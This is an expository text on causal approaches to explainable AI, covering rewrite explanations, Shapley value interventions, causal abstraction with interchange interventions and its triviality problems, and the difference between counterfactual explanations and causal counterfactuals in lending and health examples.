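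We can perform surgery on any model whose internals we can access, even if nobody understands them. An engineer might discover that setting neuron 4,017 to 0.83 makes a lending network approve every application. This could help her debug the network, but it wouldn't help a rejected applicant understand the decision. Tull and colleagues hold that surgery explains an output only if both the altered part and its replacement have an interpretation. In the floor model, for example, the slipperiness variable has a clear label, but a value of 1.4 has no meaning, so setting slipperiness to 1.4 would explain nothing.

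### Deriving the output

Lorenz and Tull calculate with causal models by rewriting, which means replacing one piece of a diagram with an equal piece. Tull and colleagues propose showing people the derivation as an explanation. Rewriting differs from surgery, which produces a diagram that usually isn't equal to the original.

They define a *rewrite explanation* for an equation D = D′ between two diagrams as a list of equations

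$$D_1 = D_1',\quad \dots,\quad D_n = D_n'$$

together with a proof that these imply D = D′. Both sides of every equation in the list must be *interpreted diagrams*, meaning that each wire has a term and each box contains a process with a concrete interpretation. Without this requirement, hundreds of diagrams tracing an input through every neuron of a network would count as an explanation.

One of their examples explains why the floor model predicts a slippery floor in autumn. With the invented functions, D is the whole model with "autumn" as its input, D′ is the output, and the derivation goes like this:

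1. Copying "autumn" gives "autumn" on both wires.
2. Sprinkler activation turns the first "autumn" into "off".
3. Average rainfall turns the second "autumn" into 3 mm.
4. Total moisture turns "off" and 3 mm of rain into 3 mm of water.
5. Inducing slipperiness turns 3 mm of water into 0.6, which counts as slippery.

Each step replaces a piece of the diagram with something smaller until only the output remains. This is just running the model and writing down the intermediate results. Tull and colleagues acknowledge that, for intrinsically interpretable models, rewrite explanations include this familiar procedure. With Rudin's list, for example, we can derive the prediction of an arrest for a 22-year-old with three prior offences from "aged 21 to 23" and "two or three priors".

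Rewriting becomes more useful when the equations cover more than one case. The floor model gives the same prediction for autumn and winter. We could confirm this by running the model twice, or by noting that both seasons have the same rainfall and that the sprinkler is off in both, so replacing "autumn" with "winter" doesn't change the inputs to the wetness box. This second derivation doesn't use the functions for wetness and slipperiness, so it would still hold if someone corrected them.

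### Approximate steps

Equations rarely hold exactly in trained models, so Tull and colleagues also allow approximate ones. This requires a measure of how far apart two processes are, chosen so that when processes are composed, a small error in one part leads to a bounded error in the whole.

For probabilities, we can measure the distance d between two processes by the largest difference they make to the probability of any event. Suppose an explanation replaces f with f′, at a distance of at most ε, and then g with g′, at a distance of at most δ. The total error satisfies

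$$d(g\circ f,\; g'\circ f') \;\le\; d(g\circ f,\; g\circ f') + d(g\circ f',\; g'\circ f') \;\le\; \epsilon + \delta$$

The first term is at most ε because passing two distributions through the same process g can't move them further apart. The second is at most δ because g and g′ receive the same input from f′. So in the worst case, the errors add up. Ten steps with an error of two percentage points each could change the final probability by up to twenty points, enough to turn a 60% chance of repayment into 40%.

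Functions on real numbers can shrink or amplify errors. The slipperiness box divides by 5, so an error of 1.5 mm in the water becomes at most 0.3. But if each of ten layers in a network can double a difference, an initial error of 0.001 may exceed 1 by the end. Tull and colleagues treat approximation informally in their examples and don't quantify it. An explanation for a real model would need to, since a chain of plausible approximations can end far from the model's actual output.

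Even two good approximations may not combine at all. Tull and colleagues describe a language model for lending decisions that is interpretable only at its inputs and outputs. Write f₂ for the model run on two inputs and f₃ for the model run on three. Testing shows that it regards employed homeowners as reliable, and that it would give reliable applicants a loan:

$$f_2(\text{employed}, \text{homeowner}) \approx \text{reliable}, \qquad f_2(\text{reliable}, \text{loan?}) \approx \text{yes}$$

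It seems to follow that the model would give an employed homeowner a loan. But that is a claim about f₃(employed, homeowner, loan?), and neither equation mentions f₃. To reach the conclusion, we would also need to know that

$$f_3(a, b, c) \approx f_2(f_2(a, b), c)$$

The structure of such a model does not guarantee this. When it processes all three inputs together, it may never compute a value for "reliable", or it may compute one and then not use it.

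The inference does work for a model that reads one word at a time and carries a single internal state forward. If the state after "employed homeowner" is close to the state for a reliable person, the rest of the model starts from nearly the same state, so we can bound the effect on the answer. Causal models have the same advantage. In the floor model, for example, the wetness box outputs a value of 3 mm of water, and the slipperiness box receives exactly that value.

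### Rewrite explanations in practice

Tull and colleagues call rewrite explanations their most speculative proposal. They say no one has yet shown in practice that sufficiently rich models can be trained with the necessary equations. Developers could build the equations into a model's structure, reward the model during training for satisfying them, or train it normally and then test whether they hold.

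The closest published test seems to be an experiment of the last kind in Duneau's (2025) *Towards a Comparative Framework for Compositional AI Models*. It used a small language model rather than a causal model. The model was built from separately learned components for individual words, all simulated quantum circuits, connected according to the grammar of a text. It read short stories about people who move between rooms and pick up or drop things, then answered questions such as whether Andrew is in the park.

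Duneau compared fragments of these diagrams to see whether the model followed the expected rules. For example, if Andrew goes to the kitchen and then to the park, the kitchen should no longer matter. The model handled a single movement almost perfectly and correctly ignored people picking things up. But rooms a person had already left still affected the result, as did other people entering the room in question, and dropping an object had more effect than it should have.

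Duneau concluded that the model had learned to answer a question closer to "Is somebody in the park?" than "Is Andrew in the park?". This explained its mistakes fairly well. The model tended to be wrong when somebody else was in the park, most often by answering yes. Duneau's conclusion also explained why accuracy fell for longer stories, which tend to mention the relevant person and place more often.

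Taking the model apart gave a useful explanation, but not a rewrite explanation of the kind Tull and colleagues hoped for. The equations that would have justified the right answers did not hold, and their failure showed what the model was doing instead. Duneau attributes the failures largely to the dataset and the small scale of the experiments. A larger model might satisfy the equations better, but testing this would take another experiment.

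Later theoretical work has clarified where suitable equations might come from. One possible source is the restructured diagrams of Gauderis and colleagues, who leave developing the method into practical tools to future work. *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) introduces *component-level abstraction*, which matches each component of a simple model with a diagram of components in a more detailed one. In the strict version, the component and its diagram are equal as processes. For example, the smoking box equals the diagram of its function and ticket.

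If a neural network implemented each mechanism of an interpreted causal model in this way, any derivation about the causal model would also hold for the network. Lorenz and Tull characterise mathematically the conditions under which one standard kind of causal abstraction extends to individual mechanisms, but they don't yet know how often typical examples meet them.

### When the arrows have to be causal

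None of these explanations requires a causal model if we only want to know why a model gave a certain output. Rudin's list contains no causal claims, but we can still trace its predictions, alter its conditions, and show that some inputs have no influence.

These explanations require different amounts of interpretation. A no-influence argument requires us to understand only the variables at either end. We can show that giving people cancer wouldn't affect smoking even if nobody knows what their common cause B is. The same derivation wouldn't count as a rewrite explanation, because it uses boxes connected to B. Surgery falls in between, since it requires meanings for the altered part, its replacement and the output.

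The diagram has to be causal when we use it to explain what would happen to people or floors. The smoking model and its rival, in which cancer causes smoking, fit the same survey exactly, so the two diagrams are equal as processes. Any rewrite explanation of how common smoking is among cancer patients is correct about the distribution whichever diagram we start from. But if we set cancer to "yes" in both, the proportion of smokers stays at 50% in the original and rises to 76% in the rival. Surgery depends on how we draw the process, so its results apply to the world only if we have drawn the right causes.

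Arguments that an intervention has no influence on a variable have the same limitation, and they also depend on autonomy. For example, the diagram of the toy weather house has no path from the man to the woman, yet holding the man in place also stops the woman.

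## Is a neural network already a causal model?

A trained neural network already meets the requirements of a deterministic causal model, because every number inside it depends on earlier numbers through a known function, and an engineer can overwrite any of them and observe how the output changes. Tull and colleagues describe two ways to treat a network as a causal model, one that includes the neurons as variables and one that leaves them out.

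Two small networks that add three numbers, x, y and z, show the difference. Network A follows an example in a Stanford AI Lab blog post, with invented weights, and network B is a variation on it. Each has three neurons between its inputs and its output.

| | L₁ | L₂ | L₃ | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | z | x − y | x + y | L₁ + L₃ |
| Network B | y + z | x − y | x | L₁ + L₃ |

Both networks always output x + y + z, and neither of them uses L₂.

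On the *input-output reading*, the only variables are the inputs and outputs. Tull and colleagues split the network's function into one mechanism per output, and draw an arrow from an input to an output only if the output depends on that input. For both A and B, this gives three arrows and one mechanism, "add the three numbers", so they are the same causal model.

On the *unit-by-unit reading*, every neuron is also a variable. A network's computational graph shows which numbers the software calculates from which, so it is already a network diagram. A and B are now different models. Both output 9 for the inputs (1, 3, 5), but do(L₃ = 0) changes the output to 5 in A and to 8 in B.

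Most of the usual difficulty of causal modelling disappears in a neural network. The effect of smoking was hard to find because nobody could run the experiment and there might have been a hidden common cause. In a network, nothing is hidden, and anyone with access can intervene and observe the result. Tull and colleagues therefore say that viewing a network as a causal model clarifies what XAI methods do but adds nothing formally new to the theory of causal models.

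Treating a neural network as a causal model doesn't make it interpretable. If the model includes only the network's inputs and outputs, the whole calculation is a single box. If the model includes every unit, it has many parts, but the neurons in the middle layers usually can't be described in human terms, so neither can the calculations that connect them. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (Geiger, Harding and Icard, 2025) compares complete access to a network with unlimited access to a brain. A scientist who could record and alter every neuron would still have most of the work of explaining thought left to do.

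### Do the neurons stand for human concepts?

According to Tull and colleagues, many people in XAI seem to assume that a successfully trained network must have learned meaningful intermediate variables, and that probing the neurons will reveal which ones. They cite Freiesleben and König's *Dear XAI Community, We Need to Talk!* (2023) for a critical assessment. Like the unit labelled "dog", a neuron may respond to a concept without playing the concept's role in human reasoning.

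In Network A, the neuron L₂ always equals the difference between the first two numbers, x and y, but the output doesn't depend on L₂. Someone who compared the neuron's activity with the inputs would find a perfect match and could correctly label it "difference between x and y", but they would be wrong to conclude that the network works by comparing x and y.

Networks may still learn human concepts, but a correlation between a neuron and a concept is only weak evidence that the neuron represents it. Researchers also have to check what the neuron does. Until they do, it is safer to look for causes among the inputs, because those already have labels.

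### Attribution as a causal effect

In a fully connected network, nearly every input has some influence on a given output, so XAI researchers usually measure how strong each influence is. Tull and colleagues observe that feature attribution methods essentially study the causal effect of features, which may be inputs or neurons, on the output. Gradient-based methods measure how fast the output changes under a small change to a feature, and perturbation-based methods replace the feature's value with another. The Stanford AI Lab post describes deleting a feature as the intervention that sets it to 0, and permutation importance, which shuffles one feature's values at random, as a series of random interventions.

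Different interventions have different effects, so the methods needn't agree. For network A with the inputs (1, 3, 5), a small nudge to any input changes the output by the same amount, and the gradient treats x, y and z as equally important. Deleting them one at a time lowers the output by 1, 3 and 5, which makes z five times as important as x. Both results are correct, and each answers a different question about the same network. (Whether an effect on the output is also an effect in the world is a separate matter.)

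Researchers disagree about which intervention to use for *Shapley values*, the attributions that SHAP calculates. Shapley values divide the full difference between a prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. We start with the average, reveal the inputs one at a time, and credit each input with the resulting change in the expected output. Since the credit can depend on the order, we average it over all orders.

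At each stage, some inputs are still unknown, and we need a probability distribution to average over them. Suppose the model is

$$f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$$

and that both inputs are 0 or 1, each with probability 1/2, and always equal. We want to explain the output for (1, 1), which is 1. The average output is 0.5, so there is 0.5 to divide.

*Conditioning* uses the known inputs as evidence about the unknown ones. For example, if X₂ is 1, then X₁ must be 1 too. *Intervening* sets the known inputs and draws the others from their usual distribution, regardless of the known values.

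| Known inputs | Expected output, conditioning | Expected output, intervening |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| X₁ = 1 | 1 | 1 |
| X₂ = 1 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1 | 1 |

If we condition on the inputs, whichever comes first raises the expected output by 0.5 and the other adds nothing, so averaging over the two orders gives each input a credit of 0.25. If we intervene instead, X₁ adds 0.5 in either order and X₂ adds nothing, so X₁ gets a credit of 0.5 and X₂ gets 0.

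### Which Shapley value is right?

The example comes from *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019), which argues for intervening on inputs because conditioning on them can give credit to an input that the model ignores. For instance, if a lending model ignores an applicant's sex but uses an input correlated with it, an auditor who relied on conditioning could wrongly conclude that the model uses sex.

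Their argument distinguishes a person's real features from the numbers entered into the algorithm. An applicant's actual income may be connected to her savings, but typing a different income into the bank's software doesn't change the savings field. If the aim is to explain the algorithm, the relevant causes are the numbers in the fields. Changing one field leaves the joint distribution of the others unchanged, including any correlations, so the explanation doesn't require knowing how income and savings affect each other in real life.

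Scott Lundberg and Su-In Lee, who developed SHAP, defined its attributions by conditioning but approximated them by intervening, because the conditional version is hard to calculate. Contrary to an accepted view, Janzing and colleagues regard the approximation as conceptually right and the definition as wrong. They warned that researchers who tried to improve SHAP by conditioning more accurately were making it worse.

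They also explain why conditioning gives 0.25 to X₂, which f doesn't use, even though Shapley values are supposed to guarantee that an unused input gets no credit. The guarantee applies to the function in the table, which maps sets of known inputs to expected outputs, and not to f itself. In the conditioning column, revealing X₂ raises the expected output from 0.5 to 1, so X₂ matters to that function.

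The main objection to intervening is that it tests the model on inputs that never occur. With X₂ set to 1 and X₁ drawn at random, half of the cases are (0, 1), which is impossible in this population. For f this does no harm. But consider another model:

$$h(x_1, x_2) = x_1 + 2x_2(1 - x_1)$$

Like f, it gives 0 for (0, 0) and 1 for (1, 1). It differs from f only at (0, 1), where it gives 2. With X₂ = 1 known, the expected output under intervening is now the average of 2 and 1, or 1.5. Revealing X₁ first changes the expected output by +0.5, and revealing it second changes it by −0.5, so X₁ gets a credit of 0 and X₂ gets 0.5. These are the credits for f swapped, although the two models agree on every case that can arise. Conditioning gives each input 0.25 for both models.

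A defender of intervening can reply that h is a different algorithm and does use X₂. This is a good reply if the impossible inputs might later occur, perhaps because the population changes or somebody enters false data. It is less persuasive for explaining decisions about actual applicants. The training data contain no examples of (0, 1), so a trained network's output there may be an accident of training, and this accident can determine the whole attribution.

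Heskes, Claassen and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Shapley Values*, report that other researchers had already raised the problem of correlated inputs. Kjersti Aas and her co-authors responded by conditioning. Heskes and colleagues instead keep the interventions but apply them to the real features, so that setting one feature also changes whatever it causes. They need a causal model of those features for this, and the attributions depend on it:

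- If the real X₁ causes the real X₂, or they have a common cause, setting X₂ doesn't change X₁. The credits for f are 0.5 and 0.
- If the real X₂ causes the real X₁, setting X₂ to 1 makes X₁ equal 1 too. The credits are 0.25 and 0.25.

In the latter case, all of X₂'s credit is an *indirect effect*, which reaches the output through another feature. Intervening on the algorithm's inputs can find only direct effects. Heskes and colleagues object that this ignores root causes, such as a genetic marker that acts through other features, and that people don't usually assign causes this way.

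Their example is a model that is given the season and temperature but uses only temperature to predict bicycle rentals. Two days have a temperature of 13°C, one in autumn and one in winter. To use invented figures for the rest, suppose the model predicts 10 more rentals for each extra degree, and the average temperature is 10°C over the year, 12°C in autumn and 4°C in winter. The prediction for each day is then 30 rentals above the model's average for the year.

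| Method | Winter: season | Winter: temperature | Autumn: season | Autumn: temperature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervening on the inputs | 0 | +30 | 0 | +30 |
| Causal Shapley values | −30 | +60 | +10 | +20 |
| Causal Shapley values, causes revealed first | −60 | +90 | +20 | +10 |

Intervening on the inputs gives the same explanation for both days. Causal Shapley values show that the winter day is warm for the time of year and that the season holds rentals down. The bottom row uses only the fact that season comes before temperature, so season, as the root cause, receives all the credit for its indirect effect. Heskes and colleagues think the choice between the two causal versions may depend on the context.

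Neither side has refuted the other, because they explain different things. Someone checking whether a model uses a forbidden input should intervene on the inputs and look at which unrealistic cases contribute to the result. Someone who wants to know how the season affects the prediction in practice needs something like causal Shapley values. They also need a causal graph of season and temperature that they have reason to trust, because the attribution doesn't test the graph. Conditioning measures how much we learn about the output from finding out an input, which is often useful to know but isn't either kind of causal effect.

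### A test against known effects

Attributions are hard to check because there is usually nothing to compare them with. CEBaB, a 2022 benchmark, provides a comparison for text. It contains restaurant reviews that people rewrote to change one aspect, such as the food or the service. Comparing a sentiment model's outputs on the original and rewritten reviews gives a direct estimate of the aspect's effect. An explanation method passes if its estimate is similar.

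When CEBaB came out, existing methods generally did no better on it than simple baselines, according to the Stanford AI Lab post. Some of the researchers behind the benchmark then developed Causal Proxy Models, which they say achieved the best results on it. One version learns from interventions on the text, and the other also ties each concept to a specific internal part of the proxy. They report that the proxies also perform well at the original task, and suggest using them instead of the models they were meant to explain.

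That suggestion matters because Rudin's objection to approximate explanations applies to a proxy that only accompanies the original. The early results also show that a method can have a causal rationale and still estimate the effects of human concepts badly. In a text, "service" isn't a single input that someone can set to 0, so the interventions that are easy to perform may not be the ones people care about.

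### Swapping values between inputs

An attribution for inputs doesn't distinguish network A from network B, since they compute the same function. *Causal abstraction* is a way to compare what happens inside. Researchers propose a simple causal model whose variables people understand, and test whether it matches the network under corresponding interventions:

1. Write down the simple model and align each of its intermediate variables with some part of the network.
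2. Run both models on a *base* input and on a *source* input.
3. Run the base input again, but replace the value of one intermediate variable with its value from the source run. Do the same with the aligned part of the network. This is an *interchange intervention*.
4. Check whether the two outputs agree, and repeat the test for other pairs of inputs.

A natural hypothesis is that the adding networks first calculate S = x + y and then add z. We align S with the neuron L₃. The Stanford AI Lab post uses (1, 3, 5) as the base and (4, 5, 6) as the source.

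| | Value for the base | Value for the source | Output after the swap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple model, S | 4 | 9 | 9 + 5 = 14 |
| Network A, L₃ | 4 | 9 | 5 + 9 = 14 |
| Network B, L₃ | 1 | 4 | 8 + 4 = 12 |

Network A gives the predicted 14, and its output would match the prediction for any pair of inputs. Network B fails, and would fail whichever neuron or set of neurons we aligned with S, because it adds y and z first. In network A, swapping the value of L₂ never changes the output, so this neuron has no causal role, however well it tracks x − y.

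The proportion of swaps that give the predicted output is the *interchange intervention accuracy*. It is stricter than ordinary accuracy, since a network can get every answer right and still fail many swaps, as B does. (Researchers can also use the swaps as training examples, to push a network towards a chosen causal model.)

A variable in the simple model may correspond to several neurons. Geiger and colleagues describe a network with four inputs that implements a circuit for checking whether pairs of values match. One neuron computes x₁ − x₂ if this is positive and otherwise 0, and its neighbour does the same for x₂ − x₁. Both neurons are 0 if the two inputs are equal, and otherwise exactly one is positive. The circuit's variable "x₁ equals x₂" therefore corresponds to this pair of neurons, and a translation rule converts their values into yes if they are equal and no if they differ. Four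 neurons in the next layer don't correspond to anything in the circuit.

Geiger and colleagues state the general condition as follows. Let τ translate states of the network N into states of the simple model H, and let ω translate interventions. Then for every intervention i on the network that has a translation,

$$\tau(\mathrm{Run}(N_i)) = \mathrm{Run}(H_{\omega(i)})$$

Intervening on the network and translating the result has to give the same answer as translating the intervention and running the simple model.

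### Errors and a common definition

Large networks rarely match a simple model exactly, and researchers may reach the simple model through several rounds of simplification. Rischel and Weichwald (2021), in *Compositional Abstraction Error and a Category of Causal Models*, define an error for such steps. For each intervention on the simpler model, they carry out a corresponding intervention on the detailed model, translate the resulting distribution, and measure how far it is from the simpler model's prediction. The error is the largest such distance. They prove that errors at worst add up. If f simplifies a model M to M′ and g simplifies M′ to M″, then

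$$\mathrm{error}(g \circ f) \le \mathrm{error}(f) + \mathrm{error}(g)$$

Whether the error of two combined simplifications stays within the sum of their separate errors depends on how we measure distance. Rischel and Weichwald give an example with two air conditioners that both affect the temperature of a room. One simplification removes the influence of one machine, and the next removes the influence of the other. Measured by KL divergence, a common way to compare distributions, the steps have errors of 0.22 and 0.39, but the combined error is 1.52, so two simplifications that each look harmless produce a bad model together. Rischel and Weichwald instead use the Jensen–Shannon distance, which reflects how easily one could tell from a sample which of the two distributions it came from. With this measure, the errors are 0.20 and 0.22, and the combined error is 0.37, which is below their sum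 of 0.42.

The bound covers the worst case over all interventions on the simpler model, whereas interchange intervention accuracy is an average over the swaps researchers chose to test. Two steps that are each 95% accurate therefore don't guarantee 90% accuracy overall, because the second step may rely mostly on swaps that the first test hardly covered.

The literature also contains several competing definitions of causal abstraction, and no agreement on which suits which purpose. Lorenz and Tull show in their 2026 paper that many of them are instances of one equation. A *query* is something we compute with a model, such as its output under an intervention on S. For a query Q_H on the simple model and a corresponding query Q_N on the network, the equation is

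$$Q_H \circ \tau_X = \tau_Y \circ Q_N$$

where τ_X translates the query's inputs and τ_Y its outputs. In category theory, a family of maps that satisfies this for every query is a *natural transformation*, a standard way of relating two functors. In the adding example, the query takes x, y, z and a new value for S. We can translate the value 9 of L₃ into S = 9 and run the simple model, or set L₃ to 9 in network A and translate its output. Both give 14.

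Lorenz and Tull distinguish *downward* abstractions, which assign a network query to each query on the simple model, from *upward* ones, which map specific interventions on the network to interventions on the simple model. Most authors present their definitions as upward. Lorenz and Tull argue that many of these are more fundamentally downward, because the correspondence is between types of question, and the mapping of individual interventions follows from it. Their framework also covers non-causal models, including quantum circuits. The equation requires only that the translations τ reach every value in the simple model. It doesn't limit how complicated they may be, which is the basis of the most serious objection to causal abstraction.

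### Is the test too easy to pass?

Information in a network is often spread over many neurons, so researchers don't only swap individual ones. In *distributed alignment search*, they train an *alignment map*, which converts a layer's state into new coordinates without losing information. They then swap one or more of these coordinates and convert the result back. The map is usually a rotation, which mixes the neurons linearly.

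With this extra freedom, network B can pass the test that it failed. Instead of its neurons, we use the coordinates

$$S = 2L_3 - L_2, \qquad Z = L_1 + L_2 - L_3, \qquad W = L_2$$

In terms of the inputs, S is x + y and Z is z. For the base (1, 3, 5), S is 4 and Z is 5. Replacing S with the source's value of 9 and converting back gives L₁ = 10.5 and L₃ = 3.5, so the output is 14, as the hypothesis predicts. The output matches the prediction for every pair of inputs. Yet B never adds x and y on their own. The map computes their sum using L₂, which doesn't affect the network's output, and then changes the neurons that do. If we deleted L₂, B's outputs would stay the same, but no alignment map could pass the test, because L₁ and L₃ alone don't determine x + y.

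Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, prove that something like this is possible in general. If alignment maps can be as complicated as we like, then under certain assumptions every algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of every network that solves it. They assume that:

- there are at most countably many possible inputs, as with text;
- different inputs always produce different states in each layer;
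- every output is reachable from some state of each layer;
- the network has enough neurons, in a suitable order, to match the algorithm's variables;
- the network solves the task.

The result depends mainly on the second and third assumptions. If a layer's state determines the input, a complicated enough map can recover the input from that state and calculate any variable of the algorithm. If every output is reachable, the map can then return a state that makes the network produce the right answer. The map therefore implements the algorithm, and the network only has to supply the input and the output.

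Experiments by Sutter and colleagues show that such maps can be learned in practice. They tested Pythia language models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. One task was to complete a sentence about two people. For example, if the sentence is about Kristi giving something to Juana, the model should supply the word "Juana". The algorithm had a single intermediate variable, the order in which the names occur. With non-linear maps, the interchange intervention accuracy was perfect for untrained models of every size, whose weights were random. The largest model began to learn the task after about 3,000 training steps, but a powerful map gave almost perfect accuracy at every stage of training. Linear maps came close to that accuracy only once the model had finished training.

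On a simpler task, comparing pairs of vectors, linear maps suggested that the relevant variables were easy to find in a network's early layers but not in its third. This difference disappeared with non-linear maps. A conclusion about where a network stores a variable may therefore depend on the researcher's choice of map. Similarly, *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026) points out that agreement under interventions doesn't by itself show where a network represents a variable. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the same two models may also have several suitable alignments.

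One reply is to allow only linear maps. The theorem doesn't cover them, and in the sentence task their accuracy roughly followed what the model had learned. But this restriction assumes that networks store information linearly, and there is growing evidence that they don't always. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because researchers may miss variables that the network uses if they allow only linear maps, but can find whatever they like if they allow any map. For the sentence task, Sutter and colleagues lean towards linear maps, but admit that they can't justify this formally.

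Another reply is to require that a map succeed on more than the original data. Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem shows only that a perfect map exists, by what amounts to extreme overfitting. When they trained a map on sentences with some names and tested it on sentences with other names, its accuracy was low. This is encouraging, but ordinary test data isn't enough to expose a bad map, since the maps for random models also worked on new sentences with names from the training data.

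Geiger and colleagues connect this to an old problem in philosophy. Early accounts held that a physical system carries out a computation if some mapping from its states to the computation's states preserves the transitions between them. A series of "triviality arguments" convinced many philosophers that this was far too permissive. Geiger and colleagues keep causal abstraction as their account of implementation, and argue that the question of which mappings to allow is best explored in connection with generalisation and prediction. On this approach, the random language models are less troubling. They can't do the task, so aligning them with an algorithm for it doesn't help predict their output when no one intervenes on them.

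Network B is a harder case because it does solve its task, and its misleading map is linear and works for all numbers. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao et al., 2026) studies matches of this kind in language models. It describes a hypothetical competent model with one extra neuron, which records whether the subject of a sentence is male or female and has no effect on anything. The model also has a direction (a particular combination of neurons) that controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. A map that mixes the neuron with this direction makes it look as if gender determines the verb, so that "the man" takes "is" and "the woman" takes "are", even though the model contains no such rule.

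In reply to an earlier example, Zhengxuan Wu and others had argued that an intervention is not inherently wrong because it uses otherwise inactive parts of a network. Unlike that example, *Parasite Features* uses a direction that is active in normal operation, and it joins two unrelated concepts. Its experiments also found such false matches with linear maps in two tasks, grammatical agreement and two-digit addition. It concludes that matching an algorithm under interventions is necessary but not sufficient for a faithful explanation, even if we allow only linear maps or rotations.

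A failed swap is therefore more informative than a successful one, provided the search for an alignment was thorough. Success is stronger evidence if the map is simple, works on unfamiliar inputs, and fails on an untrained network of the same design. For the adding networks, we could also delete L₂ and repeat the test. A would still pass, but B would not. This check is much harder in a real language model, because few directions are completely unused and nobody knows which ones are.

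## Does a causal explanation of a model hold in the world?

Suppose researchers have established beyond dispute which variables cause the outputs of a network that predicts strokes. A patient who wants to avoid a stroke still can't rely on their findings, because changing a variable that affects the network's prediction may not change her risk of having a stroke.

Tull and colleagues call a question *model-type* if it is about the model alone, such as "Which inputs raised this patient's predicted risk?", and *world-type* if it is about whatever the model describes, such as "What would lower her risk?" They label explanations the same way. They don't define the labels formally, but hope that marking an explanation as model-type will discourage people from treating it as advice.

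In one of their examples, a model estimates the probability of a stroke within five years from a person's age, profession, exercise habits and body mass index (BMI). It estimates 15% for one woman. LIME scores the contributions of her features as −0.3 for age, +0.2 for profession, +0.2 for exercise habits and −0.1 for BMI. The example assumes that the model matches the true distribution perfectly, so 15% of people with these features do have a stroke within five years.

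She still shouldn't use the scores to decide how to lower her risk. She can't change one feature and keep the others as they are. If she exercises more, her BMI will probably fall, and if she changes jobs, she may have less time to exercise. A feature may also be linked to strokes without affecting them. Perhaps exercise has a positive score because doctors tell people with warning signs to exercise more. If she gave up exercise, her predicted risk might fall while her actual risk rose.

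A more accurate model wouldn't help, since this one is already perfect. Tull and colleagues call the inference from LIME's scores to advice a category mistake, and don't blame LIME itself. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (2023), a manifesto on open problems in the field, also questions using such explanations to guide action, but it argues that the fault lies in standard post-hoc methods, which fail to separate correlation from causation. Tull and colleagues' diagnosis seems more precise, because LIME's scores approximate causal effects on the model's output and are mere correlations only when somebody applies them to strokes.

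### Counterfactual explanations

Counterfactual explanations are especially easy to mistake for advice. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* as a way to account for automated decisions without revealing how the software works. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to someone with an income of £30,000 and explains that it would have offered the loan if the income had been £45,000. More generally, a counterfactual explanation gives new values for some variables and the output the model would have returned if "all other variables had remained constant".

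Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help people understand a decision, contest it, or find out what to change to get a better result in future. To produce one, a computer searches for a new input x′ that is close to the actual input x and for which the model f gives a target output y′:

$$\arg\min_{x'}\,\max_{\lambda}\;\; \lambda\,\big(f(x')-y'\big)^2 + d(x,x')$$

The first term penalises inputs that miss the target, and d measures how far x′ is from x. In practice, the search raises the weight λ until the output is close enough to the target. For d, Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing the change in each feature by that feature's median absolute deviation (MAD), a measure of how much it varies between people, and adding up the results:

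$$d(x,x') = \sum_k \frac{|x_k - x'_k|}{\mathrm{MAD}_k}$$

A hypothetical bank approves a loan if the applicant's salary plus twice her savings is at least 60, with all amounts in thousands of pounds. An applicant with a salary of 30 and savings of 12 scores 54, so the bank refuses. To be approved, she would have needed a salary of 36 with the same savings, or savings of 15 with the same salary.

If the MAD is 10 for salaries and 4 for savings, the change in salary has a distance of 6/10 = 0.6 and the change in savings has a distance of 3/4 = 0.75. The nearest counterfactual explanation is that the bank would have approved the loan if her salary had been 36. Without dividing by the MAD, the distances would be 6 and 3, and the explanation would be about savings. Both explanations are correct, and the choice of distance determines which one she gets. Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people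 a varied set of explanations.

They tested their method on a neural network that predicts law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. With a simple squared distance, one result included a grade average of −1.6. Using the MAD avoided this, and the explanations left students' earlier grades unchanged. But for both Black students in the examples, the nearest input with an average predicted grade also changed their race to white.

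This is evidence that the network's predictions depend on race. A model-type explanation was enough to find it, without any theory of how race affects grades in the world. But Wachter and colleagues warn that an explanation which leaves race unchanged doesn't show that race was irrelevant, because each explanation reveals only some of the model's dependencies.

### A salary of 36 or 34?

The bank's formula treats salary and savings as separate inputs, but in the world people save part of what they earn. Suppose the applicant's savings follow the rule

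$$\text{savings} = 0.25 \times \text{salary} + c$$

where c is a personal constant that covers everything else affecting her savings. She has 12 now, of which 7.5 comes from her salary, so c is 4.5. If her salary rises to s, her score becomes

$$s + 2\,(0.25\,s + 4.5) = 1.5\,s + 9$$

which reaches 60 when s is 34. Her savings are then 13, and 34 + 26 = 60. She needs a pay rise of 4, although the counterfactual explanation implied that she needed 6.

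The figure of 34 comes from a causal counterfactual, computed as for Mary's headache. We worked out c from the facts, changed the salary, and let savings respond. The counterfactual explanation skips the last step, so Tull and colleagues say it is not a causal counterfactual, although the XAI literature often presents it as one.

Their argument is about the phrase "if your salary had been 36", which in a causal model means an intervention on salary. Whether savings would then stay at 12 depends on whether salary affects savings, which the bank's formula does not describe. In our example, the intervention raises savings to 13.5, so the pair (36, 12) would not have occurred.

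The inputs to the bank's formula are not a structural causal model's background variables, because background variables are independent of each other, and salary and savings are not. Tull and colleagues also consider treating them as background variables because entering new values and running the formula would then give a counterfactual, which would support the usual claim. If some unknown causal model generated the applicants' features, whether a counterfactual explanation agreed with it would depend on whether the changed features affect any of the others.

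Tull and colleagues are right about the usual reading of the phrase, but (36, 12) does answer causal questions about two other interventions. One sets both variables, so that the applicant earns 36 and her savings stay at 12, perhaps because she spends the extra 1.5. The other is on the software, where changing one field leaves the others unchanged, as Janzing and colleagues argued about Shapley values. The explanation is therefore exactly true of the model, but it is a mistake to read it as a statement about her actual salary.

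A different name might discourage this mistake. Karimi, Schölkopf and Valera (2020), in *Algorithmic Recourse*, suggest calling these explanations "contrastive" instead of "counterfactual".

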